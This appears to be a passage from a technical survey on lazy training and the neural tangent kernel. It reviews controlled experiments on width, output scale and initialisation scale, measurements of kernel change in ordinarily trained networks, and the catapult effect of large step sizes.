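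For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Kharel and colleagues bound the effective dimension using the number of regions of input space that contain data and have a constant activation pattern, together with how much the gradients vary inside each region. The bound is small when the data fall into few such regions, whether or not the neurons have moved far from their starting weights. Nobody has yet proved, without strong assumptions, that training produces few such regions, so Kharel and colleagues measure the number.

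## Controlled experiments that make training more or less lazy

An experiment can change one setting of a network, such as its width, the factor that multiplies its output, or the size of its starting weights, and keep the others fixed. If the weights then move less, fewer neurons change sign, or the test error rises, changing that setting caused it.

### Width

To check their theorem about two-layer networks, Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, each with a random Gaussian target. They ran gradient descent for 100 epochs with a fixed step size. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of the neuron–input pairs changed sign, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less, all of which agrees with the proof.

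These data are easy for the kernel because random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, which makes λ0 about ¼. Even so, the proof's bound on how far a neuron can move is about 10,000/√m. This bound drops below 1, roughly the distance a typical neuron must move to switch, only at a width of about 100 million. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the pattern that the experiment tests at practical widths. Because the targets are random, the experiment also provides no evidence about test error.

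Jacot and colleagues tested the infinite-width prediction on an even smaller problem, with four training points on the unit circle. They trained networks of width 50 and width 1,000 from ten random starts each, for 1,000 steps. At both widths, the spread of the trained outputs across random starts was close to the theory's prediction. However, 50 neurons is already wide for a network that has only four points to fit.

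Whether a wide network trains lazily depends partly on how its output is scaled. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width m on inputs in 100 dimensions, multiplying the sum over neurons by either 1/√m or 1/m. The networks scaled by 1/√m generalised poorly as they widened, while the test error with 1/m stayed close to zero, as expected if the neurons keep moving at every width.

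### The size of the starting weights

The targets in that experiment came from a "teacher", a two-layer ReLU network with three hidden neurons and fixed random weights. A "student" network of the same form, but with more neurons, learned from the teacher's outputs. Chizat and colleagues varied the standard deviation τ of the student's starting weights on the same task. Both layers are trained, and doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so raising τ acts like raising the output scale α. In most runs they started the neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel, so that a large τ did not produce a large starting output.

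In a two-dimensional experiment with 15 training points and 20 student neurons, the neurons' paths can be plotted. With a small τ, the student's neurons moved to the three directions of the teacher's neurons. With a large τ, they moved only slightly and did not reach those directions. The training loss was near zero in both cases.

In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training points and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with τ and then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. To check whether the students with large τ had simply trained for too long, Chizat and colleagues also plotted the lowest test loss each student reached during training, and the students with large τ still did badly.

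Even when trained on a fresh stream of examples instead of a fixed set, the lazy student, with large τ, stopped at a poor solution. A student with small τ learned the task. For a range of τ in between, the loss was still slowly decreasing when the run ended.

The task favours networks whose neurons move, because its target consists of a few ReLU neurons in unknown directions. Yehudai and Shamir proved that fixed features can fail to learn even one such neuron. Photographs might not have this structure, and Chizat and colleagues ran experiments on them in 2019.

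### Scaling up the output of an image classifier

They trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They subtracted the network's starting output from its current output, multiplied the difference by α, and divided the square loss by α². They trained for 70 epochs at each power of ten from α = 1, the usual setting, to α = 10⁷.

To see whether the network had become linear, they measured the stability of activations. For each ReLU neuron and each test image, they checked whether the pre-activation had the same sign after training as at the start. Stability is the share of neuron-image pairs whose sign agrees, averaged over the ReLU layers. It is the measured counterpart of the sign changes that the proofs count. If training scrambled the on/off states completely and left half of the neurons on, stability would be about 50%,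 so the natural floor is about 50% rather than zero. A neuron that switches off during training and back on before the end counts as stable.

Even if the on/off states in a deep network never change during training, the network still multiplies its layers' weight matrices together, so its output is linear in each layer's weights but not in all of them at once. For the output to be close to linear in all the weights, they must also move very little, which a huge α ensures.

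Test accuracy fell considerably as α grew, then leveled off. To give the lazy networks a better chance, Chizat and colleagues widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, a network with skip connections, sevenfold. They trained both at α = 10⁷, where the stability was 100%, and compared them with the same architectures trained normally. The last two rows of the table come from earlier work on linear classifiers with untrained features.

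| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |

Linearising lowers test accuracy by 28 points for VGG-11 and 34 for the ResNet. But something else went wrong too, because the linearised models fitted little more than half of their training images. A linear model with far more weights than training images should be able to fit all of them.

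Chizat and colleagues attribute this to bad conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are much larger than others. They computed the 5,000 eigenvalues of VGG-11's tangent kernel on 500 images with ten outputs each. The ten largest were about ten times the size of the rest, which fell off roughly like 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, which makes gradient descent extremely slow along directions with small eigenvalues. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the problem seems to come from the network rather than the photographs.

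Part of the gap therefore comes from incomplete training. The experiment shows that raising α sharply lowers this network's accuracy under this training procedure, but it doesn't measure how well a fixed kernel could do if the linear problem were solved properly. Chizat and colleagues mention a result of 77.4% for a linearised convolutional network whose design avoids the bad conditioning.

### Solving for the kernel exactly

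In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) computed the predictions of infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10 without an optimiser, using the formula that exists for the square loss. The most compute-intensive kernels took around 1,200 GPU hours. The team compared these predictions with those of finite networks of the same design and, where they could, with those of linearised finite networks trained by gradient descent.

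They used three designs. One is a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two are convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, which differ only at the end, where one flattens the final activations into a long vector and the other averages them over all image positions (pooling). The table gives test accuracies without data augmentation, under the NTK scaling.

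| Network | Finite, small steps | Finite, best tuning | Linearised, gradient descent | Exact infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 55.4% | about 49% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 77.5% | about 56% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 83.9% | about 70% | 77.0% |

The pooled network is the one to compare with Chizat and colleagues' results. After more than ten million steps, its linearised version still had a training accuracy below 90%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to conditioning as well, which is worse for pooled networks by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. The exact kernel does about seven points better than the linearised network. It does less than four points worse than the finite network when both train under the simplest conditions.

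The 2019 figures of 56.7% and 61.7% are out of date as estimates of what a fixed kernel can do on these images. With a preprocessing step called ZCA whitening, which evens out the variation between directions in pixel space, the pooled kernel reached 83.2% and the finite network 83.8%. With data augmentation and full tuning, the finite network reached 86.7%, compared with 83.7% for the kernel with augmentation and whitening. That gap of 3 points is much smaller than the earlier gap of about 30.

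Some of the gains in the tuning column come from settings that push a network away from its linearised model. Weight decay, which pulls the weights away from their starting values, added one or two points, and together with early stopping it added 10 to 15 points for the flattened convolutional network. Steps so large that the linearised model would diverge also added a point or two for the fully connected and pooled networks.

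The starting kernel of a finite network differs from the kernel of an infinitely wide one, and it can perform much worse. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compared both kernels with the trained network, using the same optimisation set-up for all three. The starting kernel performed far worse than the network even though the weights had an ordinary scale, and a difference in optimiser can't explain that gap.

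### When the fixed kernel wins

For the fully connected design in the table, the exact kernel beats every finite network, including the best-tuned one. Lee and colleagues found that most of this advantage arises because a finite network's predictions vary with its random starting weights, while the kernel's average prediction does not. When they averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks with different starting weights, accuracy rose to about 58%, the same as the kernel's. Averaging the outputs of convolutional networks with pooling gave about 85%, well above the accuracy of their kernel.

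Kernels also do well when data are scarce. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), the convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34 by one to three points when trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images. That paper, too, suggests that lower variance may explain the result. But 640 images are very few for training a ResNet-34, and the kernel's advantage does not carry over to full-sized training sets.

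Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a wide ResNet and its kernel have comparable test error on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 training images. On two families of synthetic functions that depend on a few hidden features, the network's error falls below the kernel's at around 1,000 examples and is orders of magnitude lower beyond that.

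### Where lazy training begins

Chizat and colleagues varied α over seven powers of ten at one width. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied α over eleven powers of ten and also varied the width h. Most of their runs used a fully connected network with three hidden layers and a smooth approximation to the ReLU. They trained it on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothes, sorted into two groups, and ran each setting with 10 to 20 random starts.

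The network's output is multiplied by α as well as the usual factor 1/√h in front of the last layer, where h is the width. Setting α = 1 gives the NTK scaling, and α = 1/√h gives the mean-field scaling. Test error plotted against α gave a different curve for each width, but the curves coincided when the errors were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and plotted against √h·α. When √h·α was above about 1,000, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at the start of training.

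The paper gives a short argument for why the two settings combine like this. In its time units, a lazy network finishes training in a time of order 1, and each pre-activation changes at a rate of about 1/(√h·α). By the end, each pre-activation has moved by about 1/(√h·α) from a starting size of about 1. The linear description therefore lasts until the end of training only if √h·α is large. For the two output factors of the previous section, the movement is about 1/√h and 1, respectively, as in the one-step example there.

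The kernel followed the same pattern. Geiger and colleagues found that its change over training, relative to its starting size, was proportional to 1/(√h·α) on the lazy side. On the other side, it grew like (√h·α)^(−1.3) as √h·α decreased. The two trends meet where the change is about as large as the starting kernel. On the lazy side, the change falls more slowly with width than the 1/m rate that Huang and Yau prove for smooth activations, possibly in part because the smoothed ReLU used here still bends quite sharply. When they used the final kernel for ordinary kernel regression, the test error was essentially the same as the network's, so the final kernel captured what the network had learned.

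Geiger and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, found that fully connected networks generalised better in the lazy regime, on four image data sets, and that a convolutional network did better outside it, on CIFAR-10. (One sentence in the paper reverses the convolutional result, but the abstract and the results table both match the version given here.) The data also affected which regime did better. When Geiger and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to their ten main directions of variation, the fully connected network did slightly better outside the lazy regime. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST did best in a narrow band of intermediate α.

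Widening a network at fixed α makes it lazier, because √h·α grows. It also makes the network less noisy, because the variance between random starts falls like 1/h in both the lazy and non-lazy regimes. Either change could therefore explain an improvement in accuracy with width. Geiger and colleagues separated the two effects by averaging over networks, and found that test error then hardly depended on width at fixed √h·α.

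### Which solution training finds

Two networks that both fit the training data can differ in more than their test error. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly which solution the starting scale selects in a very simple model. The model predicts β·x, a linear function of the input, where each coefficient is a difference of squares, β_i = u_i² − v_i². This is the two-weight model of the second section, with one copy for each input coordinate and without its factor α/2. All the weights start at the same value, α.

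If the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with target 1, any pair of coefficients with β_1 + 0.5β_2 = 1 fits it. The formula of Woodworth and colleagues gives the pair that gradient flow reaches.

| Starting weight α | β_1 | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

With large starting weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a fixed kernel would. With small starting weights, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set coefficients to zero. If the true rule in d dimensions uses only r of the coordinates, on the order of r log d examples are enough for the second solution to generalise, but the first needs on the order of d.

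In simulations by Woodworth and colleagues, the usable range of α depended strongly on the amount of data. Close to the minimum number of examples, α had to be tiny, but with slightly more data a much larger α worked. Very small weights make training slow, because it takes a long time to get away from the saddle point where all weights are zero. They conclude that one should train with the largest α that still generalises.

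For a model that multiplies two matrices with inner dimension k, how lazy training is depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the product at the start. This is the same combination of scale and width as in Geiger and colleagues' experiments. When the task was to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, training recovered the matrix if σ√k was small, but in the kernel regime it needed close to all the entries.

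The starting scale can also change which solution a transformer learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies small transformers that learn one of two methods for sorting lists, only one of which works on lists longer than those in training. With very large starting weights in both layers, nearly every random start led to the method that fails on longer lists. With very small weights, the two methods came up about equally often. In between, some scales consistently favoured one method and some the other, with no clear order. So making training less lazy by shrinking the starting weights doesn't always steadily improve generalization.

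### The knob and the usual settings

The networks in each of these experiments differ only in α or τ, which is good evidence that the scale causes the differences in their results. The experiments don't show where an ordinary network sits on that scale, because the meaning of α = 1 depends on the architecture, the starting weights and any factors the programmer put in front of the output. It is outside the lazy regime for Chizat and colleagues' VGG-11, but well inside it for Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks if they are wide enough. Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard starting scale for their deep non-linear networks was right at the edge of the kernel regime.

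More recent work has mostly stopped treating lazy and non-lazy training as two separate categories. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum that depends on the overall size of the starting weights and their relative size across layers. The extremes are still informative. According to the overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the same finite network can train either way depending on its output scale, and transformers at the two extremes reach qualitatively different solutions. To find where networks fall on the continuum under normal settings, researchers have to measure normally trained networks.

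### Does a larger kernel change mean better generalisation?

Göring and colleagues argue that the amount by which the kernel changes doesn't measure how much the network gains from the change. They compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on the same labels in shuffled order. No network can generalise from shuffled labels, so a quantity that tracks generalisation should differ between the two cases. They measured the kernel's change as one minus its alignment with the starting kernel. This measure is zero if the kernel has changed only in overall size.

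For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measure did not separate true labels from shuffled ones. With about 3,000 or more training examples, it did separate them for a fully connected network on staircase functions, whose terms build on one another by adding input coordinates. Multiplying the network's output by 100, which pushes training in the lazy direction, removed the separation but barely changed the test error.

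This is a good argument against using kernel change as a score. A small change in the right direction can help more than a large one, and a network can change its kernel a great deal while memorising noise. I don't think the argument shows that learning features is unimportant, and Göring and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their networks beat their own kernels by orders of magnitude on these functions. The factor of 100 also can't have taken the network to the lazy limit, because its test error would then have risen to the kernel's.

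### Forgetting

The experiments so far kept the training data the same throughout. When a network learns several tasks in sequence, moving away from the starting kernel can make it forget earlier tasks. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying a parameter γ0 from 0, the lazy limit, to 1, where features change by a fixed amount at any width. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, once on all the classes together and once on groups of classes in turn. They measured forgetting as the average relative drop in accuracy on a task after the network had trained on the others.

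When the network was trained on all the classes together, more feature learning and more width both lowered the error. When it was trained on them in turn, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold in γ0 and then rose steeply. The network's internal representations began to change substantially at about the same threshold. The best final accuracy came at γ0 ≈ 0.1 at every width tested, and on a second benchmark this value also held in a simulation of an infinitely wide two-layer network.

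Graldi and colleagues' results explain an earlier disagreement. Some studies had found that wider networks forget less, and another had found that this benefit vanishes with longer training. In Graldi and colleagues' experiments, wider networks forgot less under the NTK scaling because they were lazier. Width made little difference under the maximal-update scaling, which keeps feature learning constant as the network grows. Longer training lets the kernel move further, which undoes the benefit of width under the NTK scaling.

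How lazy a network should be also depends on how different the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied the difference by changing how many pixels they scrambled in images of digits between tasks. The more alike the tasks were, the closer the best γ0 was to 1. With many classes in each task, forgetting fell again at high γ0. The features from the first task were apparently good enough for the later ones, and the network hardly changed them after that.

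Graldi and colleagues suggest that the sudden rise at the threshold could come partly from the step size, which grows with the square of γ0 in this set-up and becomes larger than optimal at high γ0. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) multiplies all the starting weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. It treats this factor as a practical probe of the lazy and feature-learning regimes, not as a way to change only one property of the network.

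## Measurements on networks trained in the usual way

The experiments in the previous section changed one setting to make training more or less lazy. In an ordinary run, engineers choose the width, starting weights and step size for accuracy and cost, and these choices don't guarantee that the network stays near its linearised model.

### Guaranteed widths and practical ones

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved convergence with explicit constants for two-layer tanh networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Both layers train, and the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel. For 16 random training inputs in 8 dimensions, about 2 × 10⁸ neurons bring the starting kernel matrix close enough to its infinite-width limit, but the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to keep it close throughout training. For 32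 inputs in 16 dimensions, it requires at least 10¹⁶. By comparison, layers in working networks usually have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

A much narrower network might still satisfy the conditions that the proofs use. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, checked this for natural gradient descent, a method that rescales the gradient so that the errors on all training inputs shrink at similar rates. An earlier theorem guarantees fast convergence if J, the matrix of output gradients at the training inputs, changes by at most √λ/6 in spectral norm within a distance of 3‖e‖/√λ from the starting weights. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix and ‖e‖ is the length of the vector of starting errors.

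Wenger and colleagues drew random weight settings at exactly that distance and measured the change in J. For a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points, the change was still too large at a width of 10⁷. It was also too large for ReLU networks with three and five layers. For a WideResNet (a convolutional network with skip connections and extra channels) on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and by even more with more data.

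A rough calculation shows why the condition is hard to meet even with 16 points. The inputs have two positive coordinates and length 1, so they lie on a quarter of a circle, and the closest two are typically about 0.006 radian apart. That makes λ at most about 0.001. The starting errors have a combined length of about 4, so the radius is about 380. At a width of 10⁷, a random move of that length shifts each neuron's weights by about 0.12 and switches nearly 3 per cent of the neurons on or off for any one input. The gradient at that input then changes by about √0.027 ≈ 0.16, but the condition requires a change of at most 0.005. For random moves the change shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the width, so meeting the condition would take at least about 10¹³ neurons.

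The theorem shows only that these conditions are sufficient, although Wenger and colleagues call them necessary. A network that fails the test may still train quickly, but the proof does not explain its training, even for the small problem that the proof was designed for.

The same paper also tested predictions of the infinite-width theory. A three-layer network of width 128, a common choice for regression, gave very different predictions from its infinite-width limit, and making it ten times wider did not bring them much closer. In problems where a program chooses actions and sees only the rewards of its own choices, the theory gives a formula for how much to explore. Programs that used this formula with networks of width 100 and 1,024 explored far too much, and only random choice did worse.

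### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the tangent kernel through complete training runs. Their main network was a 20-layer ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a standard recipe of momentum, weight decay and a step size that started at 0.1 and dropped during training.

Fort and colleagues define kernel distance as one minus the cosine similarity of two kernel matrices. This distance can be small even when the change in the kernel matters. In the three-neuron example of the first section, one neuron's sign change halves an entry of the matrix and lowers the smallest eigenvalue by 30 per cent, but the kernel distance is only about 0.05. Fort and colleagues also computed the share of neuron-image pairs whose on/off state differs between two points in training.

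Both measures changed quickly in the first few epochs and slowly after that. The same pattern appeared in a repeat run with a constant step size, so the slowdown does not require drops in step size. It also appeared in a WideResNet, in a plain convolutional network, and in ResNet20 without batch normalisation trained by Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

The early period also determines which low-error region the network reaches. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made in roughly the first two epochs ended up in different low-error regions, and error was high along the straight line between their weights. Copies made later ended up in the same region. The kernel's rate of change fell over the same few epochs.

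One experiment tested when the kernel becomes useful by training the real network up to some epoch, linearising it at its current weights, and then training the linearised model from there.

- Linearising after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than linearising at the start.
- Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network to the end.

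The factor of three probably overstates the difference between the kernels. The linearised models were trained for only 200 epochs, and Lee and colleagues found that a linearised convolutional network can still underfit its training images after ten million steps. A network linearised later has less left to learn, so slow optimisation hurts it less. In the other direction, Fort and colleagues stopped each linearised run at its lowest test error, which makes the linearised models look better.

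Putting the weights found by linearised training back into the original WideResNet did not improve its accuracy at all, so the weights had moved beyond the region where the linear approximation holds.

At this width, the linearised model fails to match the real network early in training, even when the steps are tiny. Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network with a step size of 0.001, a hundred times smaller than usual. When they switched to this step size in the first few epochs, the real network still reached a lower error than the linearised model. When they switched later, the gap disappeared.

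### The cone effect

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the slow phase more closely in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*. They trained ResNet-20, VGG-16 and the small convolutional network LeNet on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits, and used the same kernel distance. The fast phase lasted about 2,000 steps. After that, the kernel kept changing, but within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone.

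They chose a reference kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 and measured the distance to it during later training. The distance rose and then levelled off. They also compared kernels separated by different numbers of steps, and the distance had the same upper limit for every gap. If the kernel were drifting steadily in one direction, doubling a small gap would roughly quadruple the distance, because this measure grows like the square of the angle between the two matrices. The kernel instead seems to wander within a region.

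Some of that wandering may be noise from random batches, which would not help the network. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the switch to linearised training, with 10,000 steps in total. Test accuracy was higher the later they switched, even when they switched well after step 2,000. So the small movements of the late phase improve the network more than a fixed kernel can.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a correction to Fort and colleagues, whom they describe as treating the late phase as lazy. The two papers differ less than this suggests, because Fort and colleagues also reported that the kernel keeps moving at a constant speed late in training, and that the linearised model keeps improving until epoch 30 to 90. Zhou and colleagues add that the movement stays within bounds. They also show a run with no separate phases, in which the kernel keeps changing throughout, and they do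 not yet know what determines which pattern appears.

### Networks about as wide as the data set is large

Proofs for arbitrary data need a width far above the number of training examples n, but in practice the width is often similar to n or below it. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained both layers of a two-layer network with 1,500 neurons on 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. The targets came from a function that depends mainly on one direction of the input, plus noise. They compared the results of several optimisers with the exact solution for the starting kernel.

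| Training method | Step size | Test error | Eigenvalues of the weight and kernel matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | one moves far above the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | many large ones |
| Exact solution with the starting kernel | – | 0.319 | – |

The network, the data and the starting weights are the same in every row, so width alone did not determine whether training was lazy. The network did slightly worse than its starting kernel when trained with small steps and clearly better with large steps. With large steps, the main direction of its weight matrix also lined up with the direction in the target function. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so when the weights have a typical size of 1, its first step moves every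 weight by about 0.092 at any width.

An unchanged histogram of eigenvalues is weak evidence that the kernel stayed fixed. For smooth activations, fixed output weights and a large enough ratio of width to input dimension, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss while the Frobenius norm of the change in the kernel matrix stays below a constant. A change of that size can't shift most of 2,000 eigenvalues noticeably, but it can move a few of them by a fixed amount, and those few may account for everything the network has learned about the target.

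The same ordering appeared on images. A small convolutional network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes reached 79 per cent test accuracy with gradient descent, 84 per cent with stochastic gradient descent and 86.4 per cent with Adam. The eigenvalues of its tangent kernel hardly changed with gradient descent and changed most with Adam.

### Why descent still works outside the ball

Ordinary training can reach a low loss even if the weights leave the ball. Convergence needs only a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel matrix, and keeping the weights near their starting values is one way to guarantee that bound.

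Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the kernel's eigenvalues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images every 50 epochs. In an eight-layer convolutional network, ResNet18 and a WideResNet, the smallest eigenvalue was close to zero at the start and grew during training. If the kernel had stayed at its starting value, some combinations of errors would have barely shrunk, and training corrected this by changing the kernel. In fully connected networks, which most of the convergence theorems describe, the smallest eigenvalue fell instead.

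This fits the VGG19 run of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in which gradient descent kept working outside the ball that their theorem allows. Their theory shows that, inside the ball, gradient descent converges and the network behaves like its tangent kernel at initialisation. The run supports the first conclusion outside the ball, but measurements by Fort and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues contradict the second there. A growing smallest eigenvalue would explain how gradient descent can still converge after the kernel has changed, but nobody in these studies measured both the eigenvalue and the loss landscape on the same network.

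### Large steps and the catapult

A large step size alone can move a wide network's weights out of the ball around their starting values. In a linear model, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If η is above 2/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start of training, the error along the corresponding eigenvector changes sign and grows at every step, so the linearised model diverges. Real networks often train well with step sizes above this threshold.

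Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain this with a two-layer network that has no activation function. With one training input equal to 1 and a target of 0, the output is

f = (u·v)/√m,

where u and v are lists of m weights, all starting as standard Gaussian numbers. The tangent kernel is the single number Λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which starts at about 2. One step of gradient descent subtracts ηf v/√m from u and ηf u/√m from v. Multiplying out gives exact equations for the new values:

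f_new = (1 − ηΛ + η²f²/m) f

Λ_new = Λ + (ηf²/m)(ηΛ − 4).

While f stays of order 1, both terms containing f²/m are tiny in a wide network, so the kernel stays almost constant and f closely follows the linear model. But if η is between 2/Λ and 4/Λ, f grows until f² is comparable to m. The change in Λ is then no longer small, and it is negative because ηΛ is below 4. The table shows the values the equations give for m = 1,000, η = 1.5 and a starting output of 1.

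| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | Kernel Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The loss rises almost 400-fold and then falls towards zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because the weights jump to a distant region where the loss is less sharply curved. The length of the full weight vector drops from about 45 to about 11, so the weights move a distance of at least 34, while the linearised model would need to move only about 0.7 to remove the starting error. The network has no ReLU, so no neuron can switch on or off. The kernel changes because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

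Extra width delays the catapult but doesn't prevent it. The output roughly doubles at each step and has to reach about √m, so a network 10,000 times wider needs only about seven more steps. The infinite-width theorems don't capture the effect because they fix the number of steps before letting the width grow. Convergence proofs for finite networks rule it out by requiring small steps. Du and colleagues, for instance, need η of order λ0/n², while the threshold 2/Λ is at least 2/n because Λ is at most n for inputs of length 1.

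At step sizes above 4/Λ, the kernel grows instead of shrinking, and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that ReLU networks can train at larger step sizes, up to about 12/Λ. They did not derive this limit, but suspect that the ReLU adds another way to reduce curvature. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed constant for step sizes below 2/Λ and dropped for larger ones. The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps.

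For a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from step sizes above 2/Λ. That comparison puts small step sizes at a disadvantage because the weights can't move as far. When Lewkowycz and colleagues instead fixed the product of step size and number of steps, the WideResNet still did best above 2/Λ. A plain convolutional network did equally well at all step sizes up to the maximum, so a catapult doesn't always improve accuracy.

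These experiments used the square loss and no momentum. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult for classification losses in deep linear networks when the classes meet certain separability conditions. In the ResNet20 runs of Fort and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian exceeded 2/η for a time early in training. That is the condition for an escape without momentum, but momentum raises the threshold, so this doesn't prove that a catapult took place.

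The catapult can explain only part of the kernel's change in an ordinary run. It ends within about 100 steps, but the kernels that Fort et al. and Zhou et al. measured changed substantially for thousands of steps.

### Where the weights do stay close

After a catapult, a wide network can become nearly linear again around its new weights. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a two-layer ReLU network on 512 MNIST images after ten steps. For step sizes up to about 4/Λ, this linearised model matched the real network's accuracy. The model linearised at the starting weights could not train at those step sizes. The weights stay close to values that training has already changed, so a proof built on the random starting weights doesn't cover this case.

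Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that a two-layer network at first makes almost the same predictions as a linear function of its inputs. The width must slightly exceed the input dimension, but it can be far below the number of training examples. The formula for the infinite-width kernel shows why this is plausible. High-dimensional random inputs are nearly perpendicular, and for two such inputs of length 1 with inner product c, the kernel entry is about c/4, which is the kernel of a linear model up to the factor of 1/4.

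In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, with d = 50 and 20,000 training examples, the network and the linear model had the same loss for the first 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving. Hu and colleagues say that at practical widths the kernel usually moves far from its starting value, which their theorem allows after the early phase. The theorem doesn't conflict with the fast early change in ResNet20, because it assumes small steps, a two-layer network and inputs with a simple distribution.

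Shallow networks also stay closer to their starting weights as they widen. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on tasks in sequence and measured how far the weights moved over the whole run, divided by the length of the starting weight vector. For two-layer ReLU networks on rotated digits, this ratio approached zero with width. For ten-layer WideResNets trained to high accuracy on each task, it stayed large even at widths beyond those in normal use. It did so even though the starting weight vector gets longer as a network widens, which would shrink the ratio if the weights moved a fixed total distance.

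Fine-tuning a pretrained model seems a better candidate. The model already has useful features, so a small change to the weights might be enough for the new task, which would make Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ small.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with stochastic gradient descent to classify tweets as positive or negative. It reached 95.9 per cent accuracy in training and 84 per cent on new tweets. BERT is so large that computing its full tangent kernel is impractical, so they measured only the part that comes from the output weights, which consists of the inner products of the last hidden layer's activations.

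This part changed during training. Its largest eigenvalue fell and later rose again, and its main eigenvector lined up more closely with the labels. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as the model unlearning some old features before learning new ones, within a few epochs. They did not train a linearised BERT for comparison, so their measurement shows that the last layer's features changed but not how much the change affected accuracy.

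The memory needed to compute the kernel limits such tests. Even for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten outputs, the full kernel matrix takes more than 1.8 terabytes, according to Mohamadi and colleagues. They reduce this a hundredfold by computing the kernel of the sum of the ten outputs, divided by √10, instead of the kernel for all pairs of outputs. They prove that this approximation becomes accurate at the starting weights as the network gets wider. For trained networks, whose kernels have changed, they have only experimental support.
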